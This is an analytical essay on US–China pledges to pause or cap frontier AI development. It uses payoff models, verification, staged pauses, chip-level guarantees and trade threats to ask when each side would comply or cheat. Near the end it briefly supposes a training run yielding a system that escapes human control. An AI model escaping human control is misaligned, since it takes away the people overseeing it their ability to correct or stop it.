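A government can misread its rival in two ways. It may decide that the rival would cheat whatever happened, when the rival would comply if it trusted the other side. The government then treats an assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma, and a pledge that both would have kept never comes into force. Or it may trust a rival that is determined to cheat, keep its own promise and end up with S, the payoff for complying alone. In RAND's example with a danger of 2, a state loses 2 points (R minus P) through needless suspicion and 1.6 (P minus S) through misplaced trust, so neither error is obviously safer.

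The political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that, with no authority above states, a cooperative policy that would reward both sides can be a disaster for one if the other doesn't cooperate. States know this, so even those content with things as they are may fail to reach goals they share. Jervis (1988) describes two opposite errors that can lead to war. Leaders may think a dangerous policy is safe, or they may become so sure that war is coming that striking first looks like the only way to limit the destruction.

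### How sure a state has to be

Let q be the probability that the rival complies. Complying is then worth qR + (1 − q)S on average, and cheating is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Complying is better when

q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S).

The left side is what the state gains by complying with a faithful rival instead of cheating on it, multiplied by the chance of having such a rival. The right side is the restraint loss multiplied by the chance of having a cheater. Solving for q gives the threshold from the opening example:

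q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

In the RAND example, the threshold was 80% because the restraint loss was 1.6 and R − T was only 0.4. With the same restraint loss and an R − T of 2.4, the threshold would be 40%.

A government that would never cheat in secret chooses instead between keeping a pledge and having no pledge. It should sign if qR + (1 − q)S is greater than P, which means q must exceed (P − S) / (R − S), the restraint loss divided by the betrayal loss. In the 80% case this threshold is only about 44%, because an open race is much worse than cheating on a rival that complies.

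Two governments that both want mutual restraint may still cheat if each doubts the other. Suppose each needs to be 80% sure that the other will comply before it complies itself, and each thinks there is a 75% chance that the other has the payoffs of an assurance game and a 25% chance that it would cheat regardless. Even if every government with assurance-game payoffs complied, the chance of the other complying could be no higher than 75%, so both cheat. If they needed to be only 40% sure, both could comply despite the same suspicion. So even if American intelligence reported that Beijing would like a mutual cap, Washington would also need to know whether Beijing believed the same about Washington.

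### The perceptual dilemma

Scholars of the Cold War usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, but the psychologist Scott Plous doubted this. For *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he surveyed the US Senate and people standing in for the Soviet political elite about what they wanted, and also drew on the two governments' public declarations. He found that the two sides saw the payoffs differently and that neither saw them correctly, which he called a perceptual dilemma.

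In such a dilemma, both sides like mutual arms reductions best and want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms. But each believes that the other would most like to arm alone. The numbers from the opening example show how small the mistake can be:

| Outcome for one side | Its real payoff | What the other side thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm (R) | 3 | 3 |
| It arms alone (T) | 2 | 4 |
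| It disarms alone (S) | 0 | 0 |
| Both arm (P) | 1 | 1 |

Each side misreads only one of its rival's payoffs, but that is enough to make it expect the rival to arm whatever happens, so it arms too. Each then takes the other's arming as proof that it was right.

Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, later asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred. Plous concluded that a perceptual dilemma now described the arms race better than a prisoner's dilemma did, but accepted that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

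This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. A senator who claims to prefer mutual disarmament may only be giving the respectable answer. Stand-ins could not speak for the Politburo, and foreign legislators could report only their impressions. Those impressions also varied. The Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace groups who were questioned more often saw a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma.

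The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, thinks Washington has usually made the opposite mistake. It argues that rivals build weapons because of hostile political goals and use arms control to gain advantages over the United States, and that Americans have been disappointed for a century because they expected good faith. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits this account well, since Moscow expanded it after Nixon gave up the American one. The Krasnoyarsk radar fits less well, because Moscow eventually agreed to tear it down. The institute's view also has a practical drawback, because a government that assumes every rival is hostile will dismiss any evidence that one of them isn't.

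### What Washington and Beijing believe about each other

Some prominent Americans describe a China that would race regardless of what the United States did. Bessent said in September that the Chinese wouldn't pause, and Chhabra told the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party wanted dominance, not coexistence. But Bessent's remark fits either game, because China might also refuse to pause if it merely expected the Americans to keep going. By November Bessent was reporting an understanding with Xi on human control of military decisions, so he evidently thinks Beijing and Washington share some interests.

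Chinese scholars describe Washington in much the same way. In June 2025 Sheng called the suppression of China's rise in AI a bipartisan consensus in the United States. Sheng labels the relationship a prisoner's dilemma, but part of the description fits an assurance game. In what Sheng calls the "second-order dilemma", both countries may recognise that cooperation would benefit them, but distrust stops them from attempting it. Calling the relationship a prisoner's dilemma suggests that talks could achieve little unless they changed what each side wanted, yet Sheng's own remedy is a dialogue to build understanding.

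American proposals for a slowdown have done little to reassure Chinese readers. Researchers at Fudan University note that Anthropic called for a pause option on 4 June 2026, three days after filing confidentially to sell shares and shortly after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. They suspect that warnings about AI also advertise the power of the company's models. They point out that Anthropic's two limits on military use, which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, still allow most foreign military and intelligence uses. They also cite a Financial Times report that the company had sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. They conclude that a pause proposed by such a company could become a tool of competition between states.

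However, their article contains good evidence against reading the proposal as Washington's plan. The Trump administration did not endorse it, and David Sacks, a presidential adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking government intervention to protect its position. The Fudan researchers suspect something similar. Both might be right about the company's motives and still have learned little about the American government's payoffs.

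If Washington did adopt the proposal to preserve its lead, though, that motive would also give it a reason to keep the pause. If mutual restraint locked in an American advantage, R would be high for the United States and its temptation to cheat would be lower. Beijing would then have less reason to fear a secret American breach, but more reason to dislike the bargain itself. Chinese critics who expect the United States both to profit from a pause and to break it need to explain why it would cheat, perhaps because Washington believed it could win outright.

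### Stated and revealed preferences

Leaders' statements are poor evidence of a state's payoffs because leaders can make them whatever they intend to do. In Washington in September, according to ABC News, Xi said that the development of AI should always be under human control. A leader who planned to break a training cap could say the same. Trump has said that whoever wins with AI wins, but he might say that to voters or investors and still sign a deal. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that month that no amount of American competitive pressure could justify recklessness, so a Chinese analyst could quote a prominent American as evidence that the United States favors either racing or caution.

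Economists prefer to infer what people want from what they choose, a method they call revealed preference. By this test, both governments want strong AI very much. Sheng cites the Biden administration's $53 billion programme to support chipmaking and Trump's decision to rescind Biden's 2023 executive order on AI risks. Sheng also writes that China's policy has consistently been to develop first and govern later.

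Heavy spending on AI is weak evidence of which game a government is in, because a state in an assurance game also races if it expects its rival to. Suppose Beijing starts out thinking it equally likely that the United States has the payoffs of an assurance game or of a prisoner's dilemma. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the United States would certainly invest heavily, and with assurance payoffs it would still do so with a probability of 90%, because it distrusts China. When Beijing sees heavy investment, its estimate of the probability that the United States has assurance payoffs should fall only from 50% to about 47%. Analysts who treat each new data centre as proof of bad intentions are changing their estimates far too much.

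Low spending can also mislead, because a government's choices reveal its preferences only when it has other options. China's smaller data centres show only what it can build with the chips it can get.

Rules that burden a country's own developers are somewhat better evidence, because a government that cared only about speed would avoid them. China adopted security assessments and compulsory incident reporting without any American promise in return. This suggests that Beijing accepts some delay for the sake of control, though it may have political control of the models' answers in mind as much as safety. The White House's June 2026 executive order, by contrast, favoured voluntary partnerships over mandatory clearance, according to the Fudan researchers. Ten days later the Commerce Department suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds, which could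 reflect worry about dangerous AI or a wish to keep the best models away from China.

A government that relaxes its rules may be accepting a serious danger in order to win, or it may not believe in the danger. Its conduct looks the same in both cases, but evidence of the danger could change its mind only in the second.

Talk of a race can also create the payoffs it describes, or at least the belief in them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that competitive rhetoric about AI justifies the behaviour that makes both sides insecure. Beijing also hears an American official tell Congress that China will never stop, even if the official is trying to win votes for a budget.

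### An experiment on falling behind

Governments have not yet played this game for long enough to provide much data, so some researchers have tested it on volunteers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2.

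The round payoffs also favoured Unsafe:

| | Other player Safe | Other player Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' advance predictions, people were not more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict Unsafe choices.

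The scoring may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round would win the whole prize. Even with the maximum risk of a setback set at 90%, that one round would carry only a 10% risk. Choosing Unsafe once would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe and sharing the prize. This made a small breach very tempting at every level of risk, as it can be under a computing cap.

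The opponent's previous choice best predicted whether a player would choose Unsafe. In the simpler statistical models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence is weaker for the result in the paper's title, that people who were behind took more risks. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it did not when the researchers left each player's first-round choice out of the model (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

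The experiment has several limits as evidence about states. The volunteers had two minutes a round and a few pounds at stake, while a government has advisers, rivals at home and months to decide. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt both countries. The most important limit for a secret breach is that players saw each other's choices after every round, so nobody had to wonder whether a rival was cheating.

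Even so, if people in government copy an opponent's Unsafe choice as the volunteers did, a false alarm could end a pledge that neither side had wanted to break. A government that wrongly believed its rival had cheated might start racing in response, and the rival would then see a real breach.

### Actions that would reveal a state's payoffs

A state that wants its rival to believe in its good faith needs to do something that a cheater would be unlikely to do. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that such signals can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. If a trustworthy state had a 60% chance of taking some action and a would-be cheater had a 10% chance, a rival that initially thought the state was 50% likely to be trustworthy should be about 86% sure after seeing the action. If both kinds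 of state were equally likely to take the action, the rival would learn nothing about the state's trustworthiness, however much the state sacrificed.

A signal that burdens both kinds of state equally can even deter the honest one and attract the cheater. With the payoffs from the opening tables, a state in an assurance game gains 2 if its signal turns mutual cheating into mutual compliance, because its payoff rises from 1 to 3. A state with prisoner's dilemma payoffs gains 3 by fooling its rival, because its payoff rises from 1 to 4. If sending the signal lowered either state's payoff by 2.5, only the cheater would come out ahead. A good signal therefore has to lower a cheater's payoff more than an honest state's.

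Accepting evaluators inside AI companies would help show that a state intends to comply, because an honest state would lose some privacy while a cheater would risk losing its whole project. Katzke and Futerman point out that such verification builds confidence without changing what either state would do if the other defected. They also note that a state may prefer an arms race to inspections that reveal too much about its security, so a refusal isn't proof of bad intentions. An honest government would give up even less by legally protecting engineers who report a secret training run.

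The two countries have different suspicions to answer. To show that it wanted safety and not a permanent lead, Washington could offer to let China buy enough chips to reach an agreed cap. A government that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to make that offer. The offer would be risky because some of the chips could end up in a hidden project, so Washington would need to track them. Beijing could open its chip factories' records to inspectors. It would give up some commercial secrets by doing so, and if it intended to cheat, it would also lose the untracked chips it needed.

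Anthropic's six-week delay in November was a much weaker signal of American intentions, because it came from a company, which gave up little by waiting. A government can still learn something about its rival by taking small first steps. Plous (1987), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, placed people in either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma and found that disarmament initiatives drew significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma. Under a policy of keeping to the status quo, people kept competing in both.

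No signal can bind a future president or party leader, but it may not need to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reduce the risk that a frightened adversary would start a preventive war over AI. It argues that adversaries might need to believe only that American restraint would last until the strategic situation had changed, for instance because they had gained advantages outside frontier AI. For China, the promise might need to hold only until the country had enough chips of its own to recover quickly from a betrayal.

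## Staged, reciprocal and conditional pledges

A small first step also limits what a state can lose if it has misjudged its rival. The economist Thomas Schelling made this case in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he imagined two parties, each willing to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid, and fear of this may stop them from agreeing at all. If they divide the gift into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time.

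Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, applied the idea to states. A deal to exchange $30 billion for a billion barrels of oil is less tempting to break if the two sides split it into a series of payments and deliveries. Oye thought arms reductions would also be easier to carry out in stages.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin without any agreement. In his 1962 plan, a state announces a series of small concessions, carries out the first on schedule and invites its rival to respond with one of its own. It keeps its main deterrent throughout, and goes further only if the rival does. President John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests.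 The three had been negotiating for years, so Kennedy's announcement can't fully explain the treaty. He also risked little, because atmospheric tests are easy to detect.

The best-known rule for responding to a rival is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move (Axelrod 2000). Two selfish players can cooperate this way as long as neither knows when the game will end, because each has future cooperation to lose. But a player has to see the last move to copy it, and a secret violation hides that move. A staged AI pledge therefore needs a compliance check at the end of each stage.

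Very small steps also fail Kydd's test for a signal of good faith, because a state that plans to cheat would comply with a trivial first stage to reach a valuable second one. With the monthly payoffs from the opening prisoner's dilemma, a state that complies for a month gets 3 points instead of 4, so it gives up only 1. If the next stage lasts a year, it can then gain up to 12 points by cheating. The first stage should therefore demand enough to deter a cheater, and later stages should not be much larger.

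### Twelve months at once, or three at a time

A twelve-month pause in training could allow either state to leave on six months' notice, the period required by the ABM and INF treaties. It could instead be split into four three-month stages. Inspectors would report before the end of each stage, and the pause would lapse unless both governments renewed it.

In both versions, one state starts a hidden project on the first day and makes 0.3 months of progress each month, the same rate as in the earlier pause example. Once the faithful state is free to resume, it needs three months to restart its large training runs.

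| When the faithful state finds the breach | Form of the pause | Free to resume | Training restarts | Cheater's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 months | Twelve months | Month 8 | Month 11 | 3.3 months |
| After 2 months | Four stages | Month 3 | Month 6 | 1.8 months |
| After 8 months | Twelve months | Month 12 | Month 15 | 4.5 months |
| After 8 months | Four stages | Month 9 | Month 12 | 3.6 months |

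A government could declare that the breach released it from the pledge immediately, without waiting out the notice period, but it would have to persuade its allies, and perhaps its own legislature, that the evidence was good enough. Under the staged pause, it would only have to decline to renew the pause.

The table understates the benefit of stages, because in the last row the cheater has already passed inspections at months 3 and 6. If each inspection had a 60% chance of exposing the project, the cheater would pass both only 16% of the time. On average, the faithful state would be free after 4.7 months instead of 12, and the cheater would gain 2.3 months of progress instead of 4.5. Most of this improvement comes from the inspections. If they never found anything, short stages would spare the faithful state only part of the notice period.

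Washington and Beijing already renew their trade truce for short periods. In September they extended it by two months from its 10 November expiry date, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). At each expiry date, either side can leave with little penalty, but can also demand something new. AI developers plan chip purchases and training runs many months ahead, so they would struggle to plan around a pledge that came up for renewal every few weeks.

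### When the threat of punishment runs out

Dividing a pledge into stages deters cheating partly because a cheater loses all the later stages. That threat is less reliable if one state can win the AI race, because there may be no later stages after it wins.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND extended their model from a single choice to a series of rounds. In each round, both countries choose a pace, and AGI may or may not arrive. If it arrives, the game ends and each country gets its payoff from the original model. If it doesn't, each gets a smaller return from ordinary progress and they play again. The countries follow a "grim trigger" rule, in which both keep to the baseline pace until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate for good.

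Whether cooperation lasts depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round.
- c is the expected cost of catastrophe if either country accelerates, as before.
- g is what a country gains by accelerating alone when AGI arrives, because it is more likely to finish first. In the earlier example this was 1.6.
- s is the extra return from ordinary progress that a country gets in one round by cheating.
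- m is how much better a round of mutual restraint is than a round of open racing.

Rearranged, RAND's condition for cooperation is

c + p²m / (1 − p) > (1 − p)g + ps.

The right side is what a country gains from one round of cheating. The left side is what it gives up by cheating, which is safety from a rushed AGI and the benefit of restraint in all later rounds.

The original one-choice game, with c at 1 and g at 1.6, was a prisoner's dilemma. Let s be 0.5 and m be 0.2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, p is 0.9, and a cheater gives up 2.62 to gain 0.61, so cooperation lasts. If AGI has a 70% chance of arriving in the next round, p is 0.3, and a cheater gives up 1.03 to gain 1.27, so cooperation fails.

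As p approaches zero, the condition reduces to c > g, the same test as for a single choice. The threat of retaliation then no longer deters cheating, and only fear of a catastrophe can keep the states to the pledge. A pledge that depends on retaliation is therefore weakest just before AI becomes most powerful.

Cooperation would be even harder to sustain if both countries knew which round was the last, because neither could be punished for cheating in it. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would cheat in that round. Cheating in the round before would then put no future cooperation at risk, so both would cheat there too, and so on back to the first round. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but a government that fully believed the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 might act as if it knew which round was the last.

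RAND's model keeps p the same in every round and at either pace, although Abraham and colleagues note that AGI may become more likely as knowledge accumulates. A pause that stopped development would keep p close to 1, and the threat of retaliation would stay strong while the pause held. If a pledge merely slowed both countries down, that threat would fade as they approached AGI.

This is a reason to begin early. IFP proposes slowing automated research only after it crosses a danger threshold, which avoids a needless sacrifice if the danger never appears. But if the threshold is close to AGI, the two countries would start cooperating just as the threat of retaliation was weakening. They could reduce this problem by agreeing on inspections and testing them before anyone reached the threshold.

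### Keeping the ability to restart

In September 1961, the Soviet Union broke off an informal halt to nuclear testing with a large series of atmospheric tests. The United States resumed testing underground within about two weeks, but its preparations were slow and it needed almost eight months to resume in the atmosphere. When the Senate considered the 1963 test ban treaty, the military chiefs made their support conditional on safeguards, including keeping the means to resume atmospheric tests promptly.

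For AI, readiness means keeping chips, staff and plans for the next training run. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can cap the computing power its developers use for research, but not for deployment, and still keep its lead. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, a lead of several years, but is only a few months ahead in research. The chips would serve customers during the cap and could return to research after a breach.

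In Cotra's model of research, a country with the same labour as its rival but a ninth of the computing power makes discoveries a third as fast. At those speeds, the United States could erase a 1.8-month Chinese head start within three months of resuming. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind for years despite having fewer chips, partly by copying. China could not catch up this way if the United States cheated, so it has more reason to want short stages and frequent inspections.

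### Hardware that verifies and hardware that forbids

Another way to shorten the response is to build the checks into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small secure processor to each AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing or stop it from doing forbidden work. To satisfy two distrustful countries, each chip might carry a secure processor from each side and shut down if their outputs disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they sampled one in a thousand, an attacker who slipped in 1,000 altered chips would have a 63% chance of being caught. Nobody has yet built such a system to the standard that rival governments would need.

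Aarne and Petrie calculate when a state would keep an agreement based on these chips. Call the value of mutual compliance 1. Let V be the value of winning an open race, r the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win. Losing counts as zero, like a catastrophe. Compliance is then the better choice if

V × (1 − r) × w < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a V of 1.5 and an r of 10%. With those values, the agreement holds unless the cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning. If V is 2, the threshold drops to 56%, so the result is very sensitive to how much each government wants to win. They also say that the agreement holds however large the cheater's head start is when r is greater than 1/V, but their formula gives 1 − 1/V. With V at 1.5, the danger r therefore needs to exceed only about 33%, not 67%.

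The two uses of the hardware have very different effects on w. If the chips are used only for verification, the faithful state can turn a large stock of them to forbidden work as soon as it discovers a breach. Aarne and Petrie expect this to keep w close to one half. But both states could then rush into the most dangerous research at once, with huge computing power available.

Chips that enforce the rules make cheating much harder but increase the reward if it succeeds. A state that found a flaw in the software might unlock many of its chips quickly while its rival's chips were still restricted. The faithful state can leave the pledge faster under verification alone, so a state that mainly fears betrayal should prefer verification alone. A state that mainly fears an accident might still choose enforcement.

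### Trade as a threat

In October, Salib and co-author Simon Goldstein argued that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade with China in order to get a deal in which both countries pace AI development. In the payoff table, such a threat lowers P for China, so a pledge it would otherwise refuse becomes better than an open race.

The same trade restrictions could also punish a later breach. Tariffs and export bans can begin within weeks, and they would hurt even a cheater that was glad to see the pledge end. But they would not restore any months the faithful state had lost, and they would hurt its economy too. A state that signed only to avoid the restrictions might also cheat as soon as it thought it could withstand them.

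China can make similar threats. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that Chinese export controls on rare earths, which many advanced products need, frightened the Trump administration into easing the technology contest. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, finds that Washington is torn between making deals with Beijing and strictly enforcing its controls on chips and computing power, and that a middle path is more likely than either. If Washington traded those controls for other concessions, it would have less to threaten China with.

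The next table compares these designs when an inspection exposes the hidden project after three months. The restart times are guesses.

| Design | After discovery | Cheater's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pause without preparation | The faithful state restarts in three months | 1.8 months |
| Pause with chips and staff kept ready | It restarts in one month | 1.2 months |
| Chips that only verify | It restarts at once | 0.9 months |
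| Chips that enforce rules, which the cheater has defeated | It unlocks its own chips in one month | 4 months |
| Pause backed by trade threats | It restarts in three months and restricts trade | 1.8 months, less the lost trade |

The fourth figure is so high because a cheater that had unlocked all its chips could work in its ordinary data centres at the full pace of an open developer, rather than needing a small hidden project.

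### Sharing what each side discovers

A state has less reason to race if coming second is less bad. In RAND's example, finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2. If the winner had to share enough of its discoveries to change these values to 8 and 4, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. With the danger c at 1, the pledge would change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. The restraint loss would also fall to 0.8, so the faithful state would lose less in a breach.

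However, a secret cheater might not share. If it kept its discoveries when it won but still received its rival's when it lost, cheating would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 1, or 7.2. That is 1.2 more than compliance, twice the gain from cheating without any sharing. A promise to share could therefore make cheating more attractive by insuring the cheater against losing.

Regular exchanges would help limit the faithful state's losses, since it could stop sharing as soon as it discovered a breach. The two governments could also share mainly the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, which would be of little use to a hidden training project. Making all AI research public, as the AI Futures Project proposes, could stop an honest leader from widening its lead, but it would also give a hidden project more research to build on.

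### False alarms and forgiveness

More frequent inspections create more chances for a false alarm. If inspectors visit both countries every three months for five years, they will make 40 inspections. If each inspection has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 87%. Under a grim trigger, one false alarm would end the pledge permanently.

Tit for tat is milder but can still turn one mistake into a long cycle of retaliation. If Washington wrongly concluded that Beijing had cheated, it would break the limit in the next stage. Beijing would respond in the stage after that, just as Washington returned to complying, and the two could keep punishing each other in turn. A more forgiving rule would let some apparent breaches pass, but a cheater that knew this could commit small breaches on purpose.

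A second inspection before any response would prevent most of these quarrels. If its errors were independent of the first inspection's, the chance that both would raise a false alarm at least once in five years would be about 10%. But if each inspection had a 60% chance of catching a real breach, requiring two positive results would catch only 36% of real breaches. The second inspection should therefore be more thorough than the first, with access to more sites and records.

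Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught in a small violation could win back some trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while. They think an agreement can survive as long as the cheater hasn't gained too much. But a faithful state that discovered one secret data centre would wonder how many others it had missed. If it had lost only one stage's worth of progress, it would at least have time to investigate before deciding whether to race.

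### Stages that favour the leader

Dividing a pause into stages does not change who is ahead. If each stage freezes the gap between them, the leader benefits each time the two countries renew the pause. Experts whom Qi quoted in September see the American calls for a slowdown as part of an effort to contain China. In the Huxiu essay, Li Yuhua notes that Amodei compared a speed limit on AI to the US–Soviet talks on strategic weapons. Li thinks the underlying idea is that the United States may slow down for safety but must not let China close the gap.

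The two countries could instead let China catch up in stages. Suppose a cap would let China close its seven-month gap, and they split this into four stages of 1.75 months each. If Washington discovered a breach at the end of the second stage, the agreement would have reduced its lead by 3.5 months instead of seven. China would keep that 3.5-month gain if Washington withdrew.

The leader still needs a reason to take part. Aarne and Petrie argue that even a state with an 80% chance of winning an open race might join an agreement. But with their own example values, racing would be worth 1.08 to such a state and the agreement only 1. It would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. They suggest the laggard could offer the leader concessions to make up the difference. China, for instance, could guarantee American companies a supply of rare earths for as long as the pledge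 lasted.

### The step that nobody can divide

Schelling's donors can make their payments as small as they like, because half a payment does half as much good. An AI pledge may not be divisible in this way. If one training run could produce a system that gave its owner a decisive lead, or that escaped human control, a state could not test its rival's good faith with a pledge covering only a tenth of that run.

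Accelerating progress causes a similar problem even without a single large step. A hidden project that makes 0.3 months of progress a month gains 0.9 months in a three-month stage. If its pace quadrupled, the two governments would have to shorten the stage to about three weeks to keep the gain the same. Inspectors could hardly visit the main data centres, examine the records and settle any disputes in that time. Stages defined by computing power or test results would adjust to the pace, but only if someone measured both countries' progress almost continuously.

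Hardware might prevent either government from taking the last step alone. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips whose permission to run expires unless every major power signs a renewal. The powers could limit this veto to chips used for AI research, so that hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models. Neither country could then legally begin the final training run without the other's signature.

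A state that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips could veto the next renewal, shutting down its rival's research while its own continued. Aarne and Petrie propose letting some of the signatories, perhaps even one, extend the existing permission without the others. With only two powers, that would let the faithful state keep its chips running under the old rules. But either country could then continue any work those rules allowed without the other's consent, so the rules would have to forbid the final training run from the beginning.
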